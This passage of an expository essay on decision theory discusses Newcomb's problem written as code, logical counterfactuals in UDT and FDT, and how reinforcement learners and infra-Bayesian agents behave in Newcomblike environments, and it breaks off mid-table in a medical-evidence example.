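The programmer Vladimir Slepnev made the difficulty concrete. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), he describes a completely deterministic world as a program that calls the agent's program and returns a utility. Newcomb's problem then takes four lines:

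```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

An output of 1 means taking the opaque box alone, and 2 means taking both. The program calls `agent()` once to predict the choice and once to make it. The agent can read all of this code, including her own, so she knows exactly how the world works. But to compare her options, she still has to imagine `agent()` returning a different output from the one it actually returns, and she can do this in two ways.

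| | Vary only the choice (prediction stays at 1) | Vary only the choice (prediction stays at 2) | Vary both calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If she varies only the choice, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, whatever the prediction was, but if she varies both calls, taking one box is worth 999,000 more. Both comparisons use the same program, and nothing in it favours either one. The program has no inputs, so once `agent()` is defined, `world()` returns a single number.

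One-boxers can point out that no deterministic agent could make this program return 1,001,000 or 0, so a two-boxer is comparing sums that nobody will receive. The two-boxer can answer, as Carl, the CDT agent, did earlier, that she isn't forecasting anything and that the prediction has already returned its value by the time she acts. The example also favors one-boxing more than the original story does, because in the original the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and all four sums occur.

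Vladimir Nesov shows in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that varying every call to `agent()` doesn't work as a general rule. Suppose the predictor runs a different program, `agent2()`, which always returns the same output as `agent()` but whose code looks nothing like it. An agent who searches the code for her own name finds only the line where she acts. If she varies that line alone, she takes both boxes and receives 1,000.

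In Nesov's next version, the world takes the agent's action as an explicit input:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

This version of the problem gives the outcome as a function of the action, and in that function taking both boxes yields 1,000 more. The function is still a poor guide, because `agent2()` will return whatever the agent decides. Nesov calls the temptation to trust the visible input "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to substitute the agent's code for the input, ignore where it was inserted, and have the agent look for every dependence from scratch.

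A two-boxer would deny that there is any bias to remove, since she can't affect the prediction. But the example is a problem for anyone who wants to leave the function *f* to the modeller. The person who wrote `world3` got every payoff right, yet the form she chose determines the answer for an agent who accepts it as written.

### Looking for proofs

Slepnev also proposes a way for the agent to find the dependence herself. She searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns *A*, then `world()` returns *U*". She then takes the action for which she has proved the largest *U*. In the four-line program she can easily prove that returning 1 gives 1,000,000 and that returning 2 gives 1,000, so she takes one box. If the predictor runs `agent2()`, she can still take one box for the same reason, as long as she can prove that the two programs return the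 same value.

Most of the statements she proves have false premises, because she will return only one value. Logic counts any conditional with a false premise as true, so there is a risk that she could prove nonsense about the actions she rejects. The algorithm has some protection against this. Suppose she proved that taking both boxes gives 1,000 and also that it gives 2,000. Together these imply that she doesn't take both boxes. From that she could prove that taking both gives a billion, and she would then take both, which contradicts what she had proved. So if arithmetic is consistent, and she has time for the extra steps, she won't find two different values for one action.

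But consistency does not guarantee that the values are sensible. A comment under Slepnev's post gives an example in which the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent is almost sure that action 1 would give her 1 and that action 2 would give her 5, so she takes action 2. The first conditional is then true because its premise is false, and the second is true because she took action 2 and got 5. Checking whether her beliefs are true would therefore not reveal why she ended up with 5.

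Proofs can go wrong in a similar way. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose she takes the ten unless she finds a proof that taking the five leads to more. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". Demski and Garrabrant show that she can prove *P*:

1. If a proof of *P* exists, a long enough search finds it, and she takes the five.
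2. *P* is then true. She takes the five and gets 5, and the part about the ten has a false premise.
3. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and she can prove this about herself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that anyone who can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.

She therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the five. The proof is valid, so more thinking won't correct it. If she acts on the shortest proofs instead, she takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove what each bill is worth. But the misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Slepnev's algorithm can fail in the same way once the correct theorems are too long for its search to find.

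One of several proposed repairs is for the agent to adopt the rule that if she ever proves she won't take an action, she takes it. Any such proof would then be wrong, so if her reasoning is consistent she never finds one, and every action still looks possible to her. The rule is a little odd, but it does her no harm as long as it never applies.

Another repair is to make her less certain of what she will do, for example by allowing that her hardware might fail, so that no action has a probability of exactly zero. MIRI, the research institute that published an earlier version of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, gives an example where this doesn't help. An agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. She expects going right to be disastrous because she would be insane if she did it, so she goes left. Conditioning on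 going right no longer involves dividing by zero, but the result gives her no information about where the path leads.

She could also take each action now and then at random, without being able to predict when, and observe what happens. Over many similar decisions this gives her realistic expectations about the five and the ten. It works less well if other people respond to the kind of agent she is. Suppose she applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A theft that she commits at random, once in a while, may pay off, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. A settled policy of theft would cost her the job. Her experiments tell her about unpredictable thefts, while her decision is about a predictable one. (The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy goes further and denies that learning a model can be separated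 from choosing at all.)

### What updateless decision theory is for

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent does whatever would have seemed wisest before she learned anything about her situation, as do agents that follow FDT and the other updateless theories described earlier. Nesov instead emphasises that a UDT agent infers what depends on her decision, so nobody needs to specify this in the problem.

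A card game in MIRI's version of the survey gives an example of this dependence. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his credence *p* that the card is high. He reasons accurately about Alice, and his payoffs reward honesty. Alice loses *p*² dollars. The card she draws is low. If she shows it, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob thinks she would hide either card, *p* is 0.5 and she loses 25 cents.

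Alice loses less on average if she always hides her card, although showing a low card looks better once she has drawn it. If she shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card. Her choice when she holds the low card affects what Bob would have believed if she had drawn the high one. A UDT agent takes this into account and hides the low card, even though she already knows she didn't draw the high one. To do this, she must have foreseen the possible situations, and MIRI's researchers doubt that an agent smaller than her world can do so.

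Users of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared, argued about whether a decision theory should have to find how outcomes depend on the choice. In 2011 Slepnev posted a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. This variant causes difficulties for UDT, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists several later attempts to deal with it.

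One commenter thought the trouble came from confusing decision theories with strategies. In their scheme, a decision theory receives the source code of a world and returns a strategy, which is a function from the available information to a decision. The world program then takes the strategy as input. It may call the strategy any number of times, for predictions as well as real choices, but may not refer to the agent's choices in any other way. A predictor inside the world can therefore simulate the agent's strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Without some such restriction, the commenter argued, one could invent a problem that only a ridiculous decision theory would win.

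Nesov objected that nobody can check whether a world obeys the restriction. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename every symbol, run the copy inside several layers of emulators and put the result in a program that also simulates a planet with a few billion people. The world would then depend on the agent's decision without visibly referring to her. The commenter answered that this breaks the rules, because the author of a world has to finish it before the strategy exists. Nesov replied that copying the agent's code doesn't require knowing her strategy, and that "we don't get to choose the real world".

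He then said the commenter was assuming that someone had already correctly worked out how outcomes depend on actions, which is the problem UDT exists to solve. The commenter said the two of them were starting from very different definitions, and proposed to resume the discussion after writing a post that set out the definitions from the beginning.

Both had a point. The commenter's scheme is a good way to write a decision problem, because the author has to state everything that depends on the strategy, including the prediction. For the four-line program, this means varying both calls. But the author can do this only because she sees the world from outside. MIRI's researchers say that anyone who can consider plugging different agents into a problem has already divided the universe into an agent and "a hole for the agent". They think making that division is most of the work, and an agent inside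 the world has to do it herself.

It is also unclear whether UDT itself finds how outcomes depend on the choice. According to Nesov, Dai's original description leaves the inference of logical consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". An agent that consults such a module is much like one that is given a graph. Slepnev's search for proofs is a definite procedure for at least some simple worlds, though he calls it completely impractical. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) also tries to specify the parts. It gives the agent one module that tries to run a function and another that looks for proofs that two functions are structurally similar and so return the same value. The second module could prove that `agent2()` is a disguised copy of `agent()`.

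### The missing graph in functional decision theory

FDT uses a formula where UDT uses a module, but the formula needs a graph of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares would need no graph if they could define an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities as if that sentence were true. The agent could then work out, for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are unproved claims about prime numbers.) It isn't clear how to define this operation, so they require the agent to be given the graph as an input.

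Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had given a comparable account of logical dependence when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. They weren't sure that anyone could do so satisfactorily within Pearl's framework, and they called the task "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

Nesov's `agent2()` shows how an FDT agent's choice depends on the graph. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's decision procedure to the output of `agent2()`, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. If whoever drew the graph left out that arrow, the agent calculates that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more and takes both. She uses the same formula in both cases, and applying it would not reveal the omission.

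CDT relies on a supplied graph too, but a randomised experiment can test a doubtful causal arrow. No such experiment can test a logical dependence, because nobody can change the result of 6288 + 1048 and see what a calculator in Tokyo then does. Running two programs on many inputs and finding that they always agree is good evidence of a correlation. But FDT agents are supposed to distinguish correlations that reflect a shared computation from coincidental ones, such as two calculators both happening to be pink, and this requires understanding how the programs work.

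A more modest version of FDT counts two algorithms as equivalent only if somebody can construct the equivalence, instead of giving a general account of when algorithms are the same. The agent takes what CDT recommends as her default, then searches for structural matches that probably hold. This avoids logical counterfactuals, but it makes the search for dependence a step in the theory, as Nesov wanted.

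### Is the impossible supposition necessary?

An FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function returns a value that it doesn't return. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT needs this supposition. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in the present decision problem". That may be false, but it isn't impossible, since there could be agents who choose *A*.

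This would apparently be enough in Newcomb's problem. If the agent were someone who takes one box, a predictor who had studied her would probably have foreseen that and filled the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually uses, so she would have to suppose that everyone predicting that function treats it as if it behaved like the substitute. This brings back the impossible supposition. Their argument is sound if the agent holds fixed which function the predictor examined. But it is hard to see why she should, because if she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that kind of agent instead. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares keep their agents certain, under every supposition,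 that they follow FDT, and don't explain why.

On his alternative, if an agent were a different kind of agent, her twin in another room might not change with her. Under FDT the twin changes too, because both compute the same function. Anyone who thinks the agent should cooperate with her twin therefore has a reason to prefer FDT's supposition, even though it is impossible.

Schwarz regards this wider reach as a fault. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a good chance he would never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. As in the four-line program, the same decision procedure runs twice, here in the father and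 the son, and FDT tells the son to treat both choices as changing together. If he instead supposed that he is the kind of man who stays childless, his father's choice could stay the same.

He also has three worries about supposing a mathematical falsehood:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If suppositions work as they do in a proof by contradiction, then if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
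- The agent's probabilities under the supposition would be incoherent. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false.
- The supposition is about a function in general, with no particular time or place. It is unclear whether the agent may hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

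Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure had another output. But the comparison with mathematicians is weak in one respect, because they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while Fiona, the FDT agent, is almost certain that her procedure outputs "take one box" and has to suppose that it doesn't.

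### Listing possible worlds instead

*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) rejects the search for how outcomes depend on the choice. It proposes that an agent does not influence what happens, and that what feels to her like making a choice is discovering which possible world she is in. To analyse a problem, one lists the possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities, without using causal graphs or counterfactuals.

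The method is quick when agents and predictors are perfect. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, there is one world where both twins cooperate and another where both defect and are worse off. There is no world where only one defects, so the method doesn't have to consider that case. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also has two worlds, and the agent is rich only in the one where it takes a single box.

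When correlations are imperfect, the listed worlds need weights, and choosing them revives the dispute between EDT and CDT. In the smoking lesion case, *Decisions are not about changing the world* lists eight worlds and concludes that the agent who smokes has the higher expected utility. This requires the lesion to be almost equally common in the worlds where she smokes and in those where she doesn't. But in the population described earlier, the lesion is far more common among smokers, and weighting the eight worlds to match favours refraining, as in EDT. Smoking comes out ahead only if the probability of the lesion is held fixed whether or not she smokes, as in CDT.

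Someone also has to decide which worlds go on the list. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it has them sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Among the worlds where the letter arrives, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so she should apparently pay. If the list also includes the worlds where no letter comes, and the probability of termites is *q*, payers lose 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) on average and refusers lose 1,000,000*q*, so she should refuse. The proposal uses the longer list and recommends refusing, but an EDT agent could use the shorter one without miscounting anything.

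A complete list of possible worlds may still leave the agent without a decision. The same work discusses an absent-minded driver who comes to one or two junctions. He gets 0 if he turns off at the first, 4 if he turns off at the second, and 1 if he never turns off. He can't tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has already passed one. The best of these three worlds is the one worth 4, but no firm decision to turn off or go on will take him there, because he would do the same at both junctions.

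If he could randomise, and went on with probability *c* at each junction, his expected payoff would be

$$4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2$$

which is highest at *c* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He gets this figure by working out how the outcome depends on a choice that he makes at both junctions. The three utilities alone would not have told him.

Defenders can answer that they are describing what agents do and that the driver will end up wherever his algorithm takes him. One reader objected that real drivers use steering wheels to steer their cars. According to the proposal, this way of thinking also "lets us make better decisions". To make better decisions this way, an agent has to sort the worlds by what she does in them, compare the averages and act as she does in the best group. She is then maximising *f*(*a*) again, with *f* given by how she sorted and weighted the worlds.

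## The view that learning a model and choosing cannot be separated

An agent who sorts possible worlds by what she does in them also needs to know how likely each world is, and she has to learn that from experience. The views described so far mostly begin after this learning is done. *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019) described how far researchers were from a complete formal theory, and Vanessa Kosoy replied in a comment that academic philosophers and MIRI's researchers both wrongly treat learning a model and making a decision from it as separate problems. In her view, they ignore the learning, assume that the model has a particular form, such as a causal graph, and then compare theories like EDT and CDT.

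Kosoy objects on the grounds that a type of model is meaningful only if it comes with a method for learning models of that type. FDT's graph of logical dependence fails this test because nobody has explained how an agent could learn such a graph. Causal graphs do better, but the graph an agent learns from experience may differ from the one a philosopher would draw for that agent.

### Learning to take one box

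Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and learns by reinforcement, trying both actions and increasingly repeating the one that has earned more. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns about 990,000 a round and two-boxing about 11,000, so the agent comes to take one box. Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learner would do the same. She adds that such a learner looks like a CDT agent, because its model links its past actions to what it observes next and treats those actions as uncaused. But the agent has come to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there.

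Kosoy's learner ends up with a model much like the one described earlier, in which the payoff is a lottery run after the choice, so that even a CDT agent takes one box. In the earlier case the modeller had made a mistake, whereas the learner arrives at her model from an accurate record of what has happened to her.

Finnveden thinks that reinforcement learners without an explicit model follow EDT in most or all situations, and he wasn't sure why Kosoy compared them to CDT agents. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a simulation in which standard learners took the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. This result is consistent with both Finnveden's description and Kosoy's comparison.

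The letter about termites requires a different method. An environment that contains the predictor is more complex than the agent, so the agent can't have a complete model of it. Kosoy gives the agent incomplete models, which predict some things and leave others unspecified. The agent judges each plan by the worst result a model allows.

Suppose the letter comes up in round after round, termites cost $1,000,000, and the house has them in 10% of rounds. Two incomplete models fit everything the agent observes:

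- Termites come in 10% of rounds, whatever letters arrive and whatever she pays. If this is true, she can limit her average loss to $100,000 a round by refusing to pay.
- If she pays when a letter arrives, there are no termites. This leaves open how often letters arrive. In the worst case none do and she has termites every round, so the model guarantees only that she loses no more than $1,000,000.

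She acts on the first model and refuses. Her observations can't have ruled out the second model, because an honest predictor never sends a letter to someone who will pay and has termites. She disregards the second model because it guarantees her too little. This supports Kosoy's claim that learning and choosing interact, since her standard for choosing determines which of her models affect what she does. But she still needs that standard, and hers, preparing for the worst case, is contested.

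### Demski's replies

Abram Demski agreed that decision theorists shouldn't separate learning from choosing. His replies tested how many of the standard problems Kosoy's approach could solve.

Counterfactual mugging is one difficult problem. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. An agent who always pays gains $4,950 on average, but once she has seen tails, paying only costs her money. Kosoy conceded that her incomplete models can't represent a payment that depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation. She also doubted that any agent could learn of such a dependence by observation.

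Kosoy suggested letting the agent commit before the toss, so that it could observe what happens when it does. Demski worried that an agent might make stupid commitments before it knew much about the world, and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time. She also doubted that every sophisticated agent needs to be able to solve this problem.

They spent longer on the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Kosoy said that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and will take one box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will end up taking both. Kosoy doubted that the second case was a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was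 a single line of code that always defects, with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will.

Demski then supposed that the agent meets the predictor rarely and cares little about the distant future. In a simple version, the predictor fills the box if and only if she took one box last time. Taking one box costs her $1,000 now and gains her $1,000,000 at the next meeting, so two-boxing is better only if she values a dollar at the next meeting at less than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy said that an agent with such preferences should take both boxes, because she is getting what she wants. Demski disagreed, arguing that if the predictor could already reason well about the agent at their first meeting, someone who predictably takes one box would be richer from the start, however impatient she was.

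Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. She also pointed out that an agent with more computing power than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent has no motive to do that, and could instead decide early in its deliberation, while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to follow. It could learn the value of deciding early by practising on smaller problems.

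Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and worked out how her own kind of agent might learn it. She treated the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the agent consider the hypothesis "if I don't run expensive programs and I cooperate, the predictor will also cooperate". An agent that learns this will keep its reasoning simple and cooperate.

This may be the best case for Kosoy's view. The length and difficulty of the agent's deliberation affect what the predictor does, so her model has to include the effects of her own thinking. She therefore can't complete the model before she deliberates.

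Kosoy was least sure about cooperation between agents who reason alike, such as the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. At first she doubted that good agents should have to reach an outcome that can't be improved for everyone, while Demski thought it reasonable to require this of agents who share an algorithm. She moved towards his position after sketching a result for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players care about the distant future and each responds only to the other's last move. She was fairly confident that mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome of a certain kind, but she hadn't proved it.

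Another commenter, Chris Leong, objected to Kosoy's starting point, arguing that using a model that treats learning and choosing as separate doesn't commit anyone to thinking that they are. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but someone who uses it to find the volume of a sphere needs only a good approximation. Treating learning and choosing as separate seems to be a good approximation for the student and her exam, since how she reasons about studying has no effect on how hard the exam is, but it is a much worse one when a predictor is following her reasoning.

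### An input that depends on the rule

EDT has a related problem even without repeated rounds. Its input is a probability distribution that describes the agent's situation. If the agent follows EDT, an accurate distribution has to include that fact, but EDT's recommendation depends on the distribution. So nobody can complete the distribution without already knowing what EDT will recommend.

Some defenders of EDT use this view to reject the usual counterexamples. In one example, a lesion makes everyone who has it jump into a volcano, and nobody else jumps. These people might all be following the rule "check whether I have the lesion, and jump if I do". An EDT agent follows a different rule, so the correlation between the lesion and jumping doesn't apply to her.

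The smoking lesion has a similar weakness. In the population described earlier, smokers usually had the lesion, so EDT recommended refraining. If everybody follows EDT and nobody can tell whether they have the lesion, they all refrain, and the correlation behind the advice disappears. If smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, EDT rates smoking 1,000 higher than refraining.

Nobody smokes any more, so whether they would then start depends on how they fill the gap this leaves in their data. Suppose a few people smoke by accident, including 0.9% of those with the lesion and 0.1% of those without it. Nine in ten smokers then have the lesion. Smoking is worth 109,000 and refraining about 502,000, so everybody continues to refrain. If accidents are equally common in both groups, smoking is worth more than refraining and everybody takes it up. EDT can therefore lead everybody to smoke or everybody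 to refrain, depending on who smokes by accident.

Critics reply that this defence would also rule out useful evidence. Suppose everyone who has fallen off a cliff was drunk, and none of them was following EDT. An EDT agent who ignored their record for that reason would lose her evidence that drinking near cliffs is dangerous. She needs to know which correlations will still hold when she decides by a different rule. A causal graph would help, because drinking causes falls whatever rule the drinker follows, whereas smoking doesn't cause the lesion. But the EDT formula doesn't use the graph, so she would have to use it earlier, when constructing her probability distribution.

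An agent who knows her own rule also runs into the problem of zero probabilities described earlier. An ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows, including which action EDT recommends. When she evaluates any other action, she conditions on something she knows won't happen.

One could reply that she supposes only that she sees herself take the action, not that EDT recommends it. But if she is certain that she follows EDT, seeing herself take the action implies that EDT recommends it. If she allows for a fault in her hardware, the cosmic ray problem returns. She could avoid the contradiction by imagining a world in which she acts differently, without updating on that action as evidence, but this is closer to what CDT does.

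### A model and a choice that fit each other

Someone who wants to separate learning from choosing can reply that this circularity is no worse than a pair of equations with two unknowns. The model must correctly predict the agent's choice, and the rule must select that choice from the model. One can specify the rule separately, then look for a model and a choice that satisfy both conditions.

Richard Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability, from the 1980s, is an example. Jeffrey distinguishes a decision from the act that carries it out, since an agent who has decided on one act might still perform another. A decision is ratifiable if, given that the agent has made it, no other act has a higher expected utility than the act decided on.

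Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's decision with 99% accuracy. Given that she has decided to take one box, the opaque box is probably full. Taking it alone is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 991,000, so her decision isn't ratifiable. Given that she has decided to take both, the opaque box is probably empty. Taking both is worth 11,000 and taking one is worth 10,000, so this decision is ratifiable. An EDT agent who restricts herself to ratifiable decisions therefore takes both boxes.

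Ratifiability helps less if no firm decision meets the condition. In Death in Damascus, an example from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but whichever she decides to do, the other would be better.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, let Death predict only how likely she is to stay or flee. If surviving is worth 10 and she stays with probability *q*, staying is worth 10(1 − *q*) and fleeing is worth 10*q*. The two are equal only when *q* is one half, so tossing a fair coin is ratifiable. It also gives her the highest possible average, 5. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, meaning that a small change in them never causes a sudden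 jump in the outcomes.

There can also be more than one ratifiable policy. In another of their examples, an agent plays a game with someone who follows the same policy. If both choose *a*, each gets 2; if both choose *b*, each gets 1; otherwise they get nothing. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, because neither player gains by switching alone. Choosing *a* a third of the time is ratifiable too. These policies earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average. In each case the model correctly forecasts the choice, and the choice is best given the model, so the agent needs some further principle to decide which pair of model and policy to adopt.

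### When the environment responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues study agents that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, because if another action were better given that policy, the agent would eventually notice and switch.

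In their version of Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. The transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box.

| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
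| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But in every row, taking both earns 5 more, so an agent that keeps trying both actions learns to prefer two-boxing. As it takes both boxes more often, the opaque box is full less often. The agent ends up earning 5 a round, with estimates that are perfectly accurate for the policy it follows. An agent that stops experimenting early can do better, because it may settle on one box without discovering the extra 5 and go on earning 10.

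So Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will take one box isn't true of every version of the problem. It holds if the predictor forecasts each individual choice with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With 99% accuracy and these payoffs, one-boxing would earn 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, and the learner would face an ordinary environment. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, because someone who has read a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing what it will do each time. In her exchange with Demski, Kosoy had said she thought an incomplete model could represent a predictor who responds to probabilities, though it would be complicated and harder to learn.

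Learning doesn't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers here. More rounds wouldn't help, because the learner's estimates are already correct.

Bell and colleagues also describe an experiment with self-driving cars. Each day a car chooses at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving might turn out best, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for the longer journeys. But once the company sells cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off. The journeys become even longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. As with the would-be security guard's random thefts, the experiment measured the effects of occasional actions, not of a settled policy.

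Sometimes a learner can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that always picks the city with the higher current estimate, apart from occasional experiments, never reaches that policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. A common type of learner, which chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates, tends to move away from that policy whenever it gets close, so it won't arrive there even though the policy satisfies the conditions on both model and choice.

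In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped develop. As in her earlier proposal, hypotheses can leave some probabilities open, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected utility. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing, and the predictor again responds to the agent's probabilities. The agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy.

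It succeeds because it compares whole policies and accounts for how the prediction depends on each. But Aryal and colleagues give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they acknowledge that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent could learn how the predictor responds, which is the part Kosoy expected to be difficult.

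Their agent does learn in another experiment, in which the environment doesn't respond to its policy. It plays a machine with two levers, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30%. In a risky world, the better lever also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that its world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and prepares for the worse case.

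When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent began 99% confident that its world was safe, it had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent had the right probability, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Preparing for the worst case protects an agent from a bad initial model, but makes it perform much worse if the model was good.

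Rewards can also have a decision theory built into them. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. The agent's behaviour then depends on two decision theories, the one it uses to maximise the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Learning from such rewards doesn't avoid the choice between conditioning and intervening, because the overseer has to make it to produce the scores.

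Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many of them. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) acknowledges that its results implicitly use CDT and leaves open how prediction and optimisation should interact in problems like Newcomb's.

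### When the environment responds to belief

An environment could also respond to what an agent believes. Suppose she can do magic if and only if she believes she can. Either belief would be accurate once she held it, so she can't use evidence to choose between them. Magic is useful, however, so it seems she should believe she can do it. Some people conclude that decision theory must come before the theory of how to form beliefs, or that the two must work together.

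A critic of this argument replied that decision theory is meant for situations in which an agent's outcomes depend only on her decisions. If they can also depend on her internal state, the critic argued, no decision theory can be the best one, because she could be penalized just for using it.

That reply excludes the case without explaining what she should believe. Someone who wants to keep the tasks separate can better answer that the agent knows in advance that she will be able to do magic if she comes to believe she can. This is true whether or not she believes in magic, so her model can include it, and adopting the belief is then one of her options. The only belief she has to leave open until she chooses is whether she can do magic.

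A related proposal defines knowledge by what an agent can do. On this definition, she knows whether it is raining if she can make her action depend on it, for example by taking an umbrella only when it rains. She then can't know her own action while she still has a choice. If she did, she could follow the policy "go left if I go right, and otherwise go right", which nobody can carry out. Oddly, the definition also implies that an agent with only one available action knows everything. It makes an account of what she knows depend on an account of what she could do, which was one of the things a decision theory seemed to need from a model.

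The critic of the magic case accepted a more ordinary reason to let decisions influence beliefs. An agent with limited time has to decide what to think about, such as which theorem to try to prove next, and that choice will affect what she believes when she acts. A defender of separation could treat this as an earlier decision, made with an earlier model. But deciding what to think about also takes time, so at some point the agent has to start thinking without first deciding what to think about.

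## Whether the disagreement is only about words

An agent with limited time can treat the choice of what to think about as an earlier decision or as part of forming her beliefs, and she may end up thinking about the same things either way. The dispute over what a decision theory includes could be similar. If people who divide the three tasks differently would all act alike, they disagree only about which tasks to call "decision theory".

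### One treatment, two descriptions

A critic posed a problem like this in an online argument about whether EDT can handle medical evidence. In a study, doctors decided who got a drug based on each patient's vital signs. A new patient arrives from the same population, and nobody can measure her vital signs. Should she get the drug?

Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients in the study were in poor condition and half in good condition.

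| Condition | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Good | 10% | 5% | 10% |

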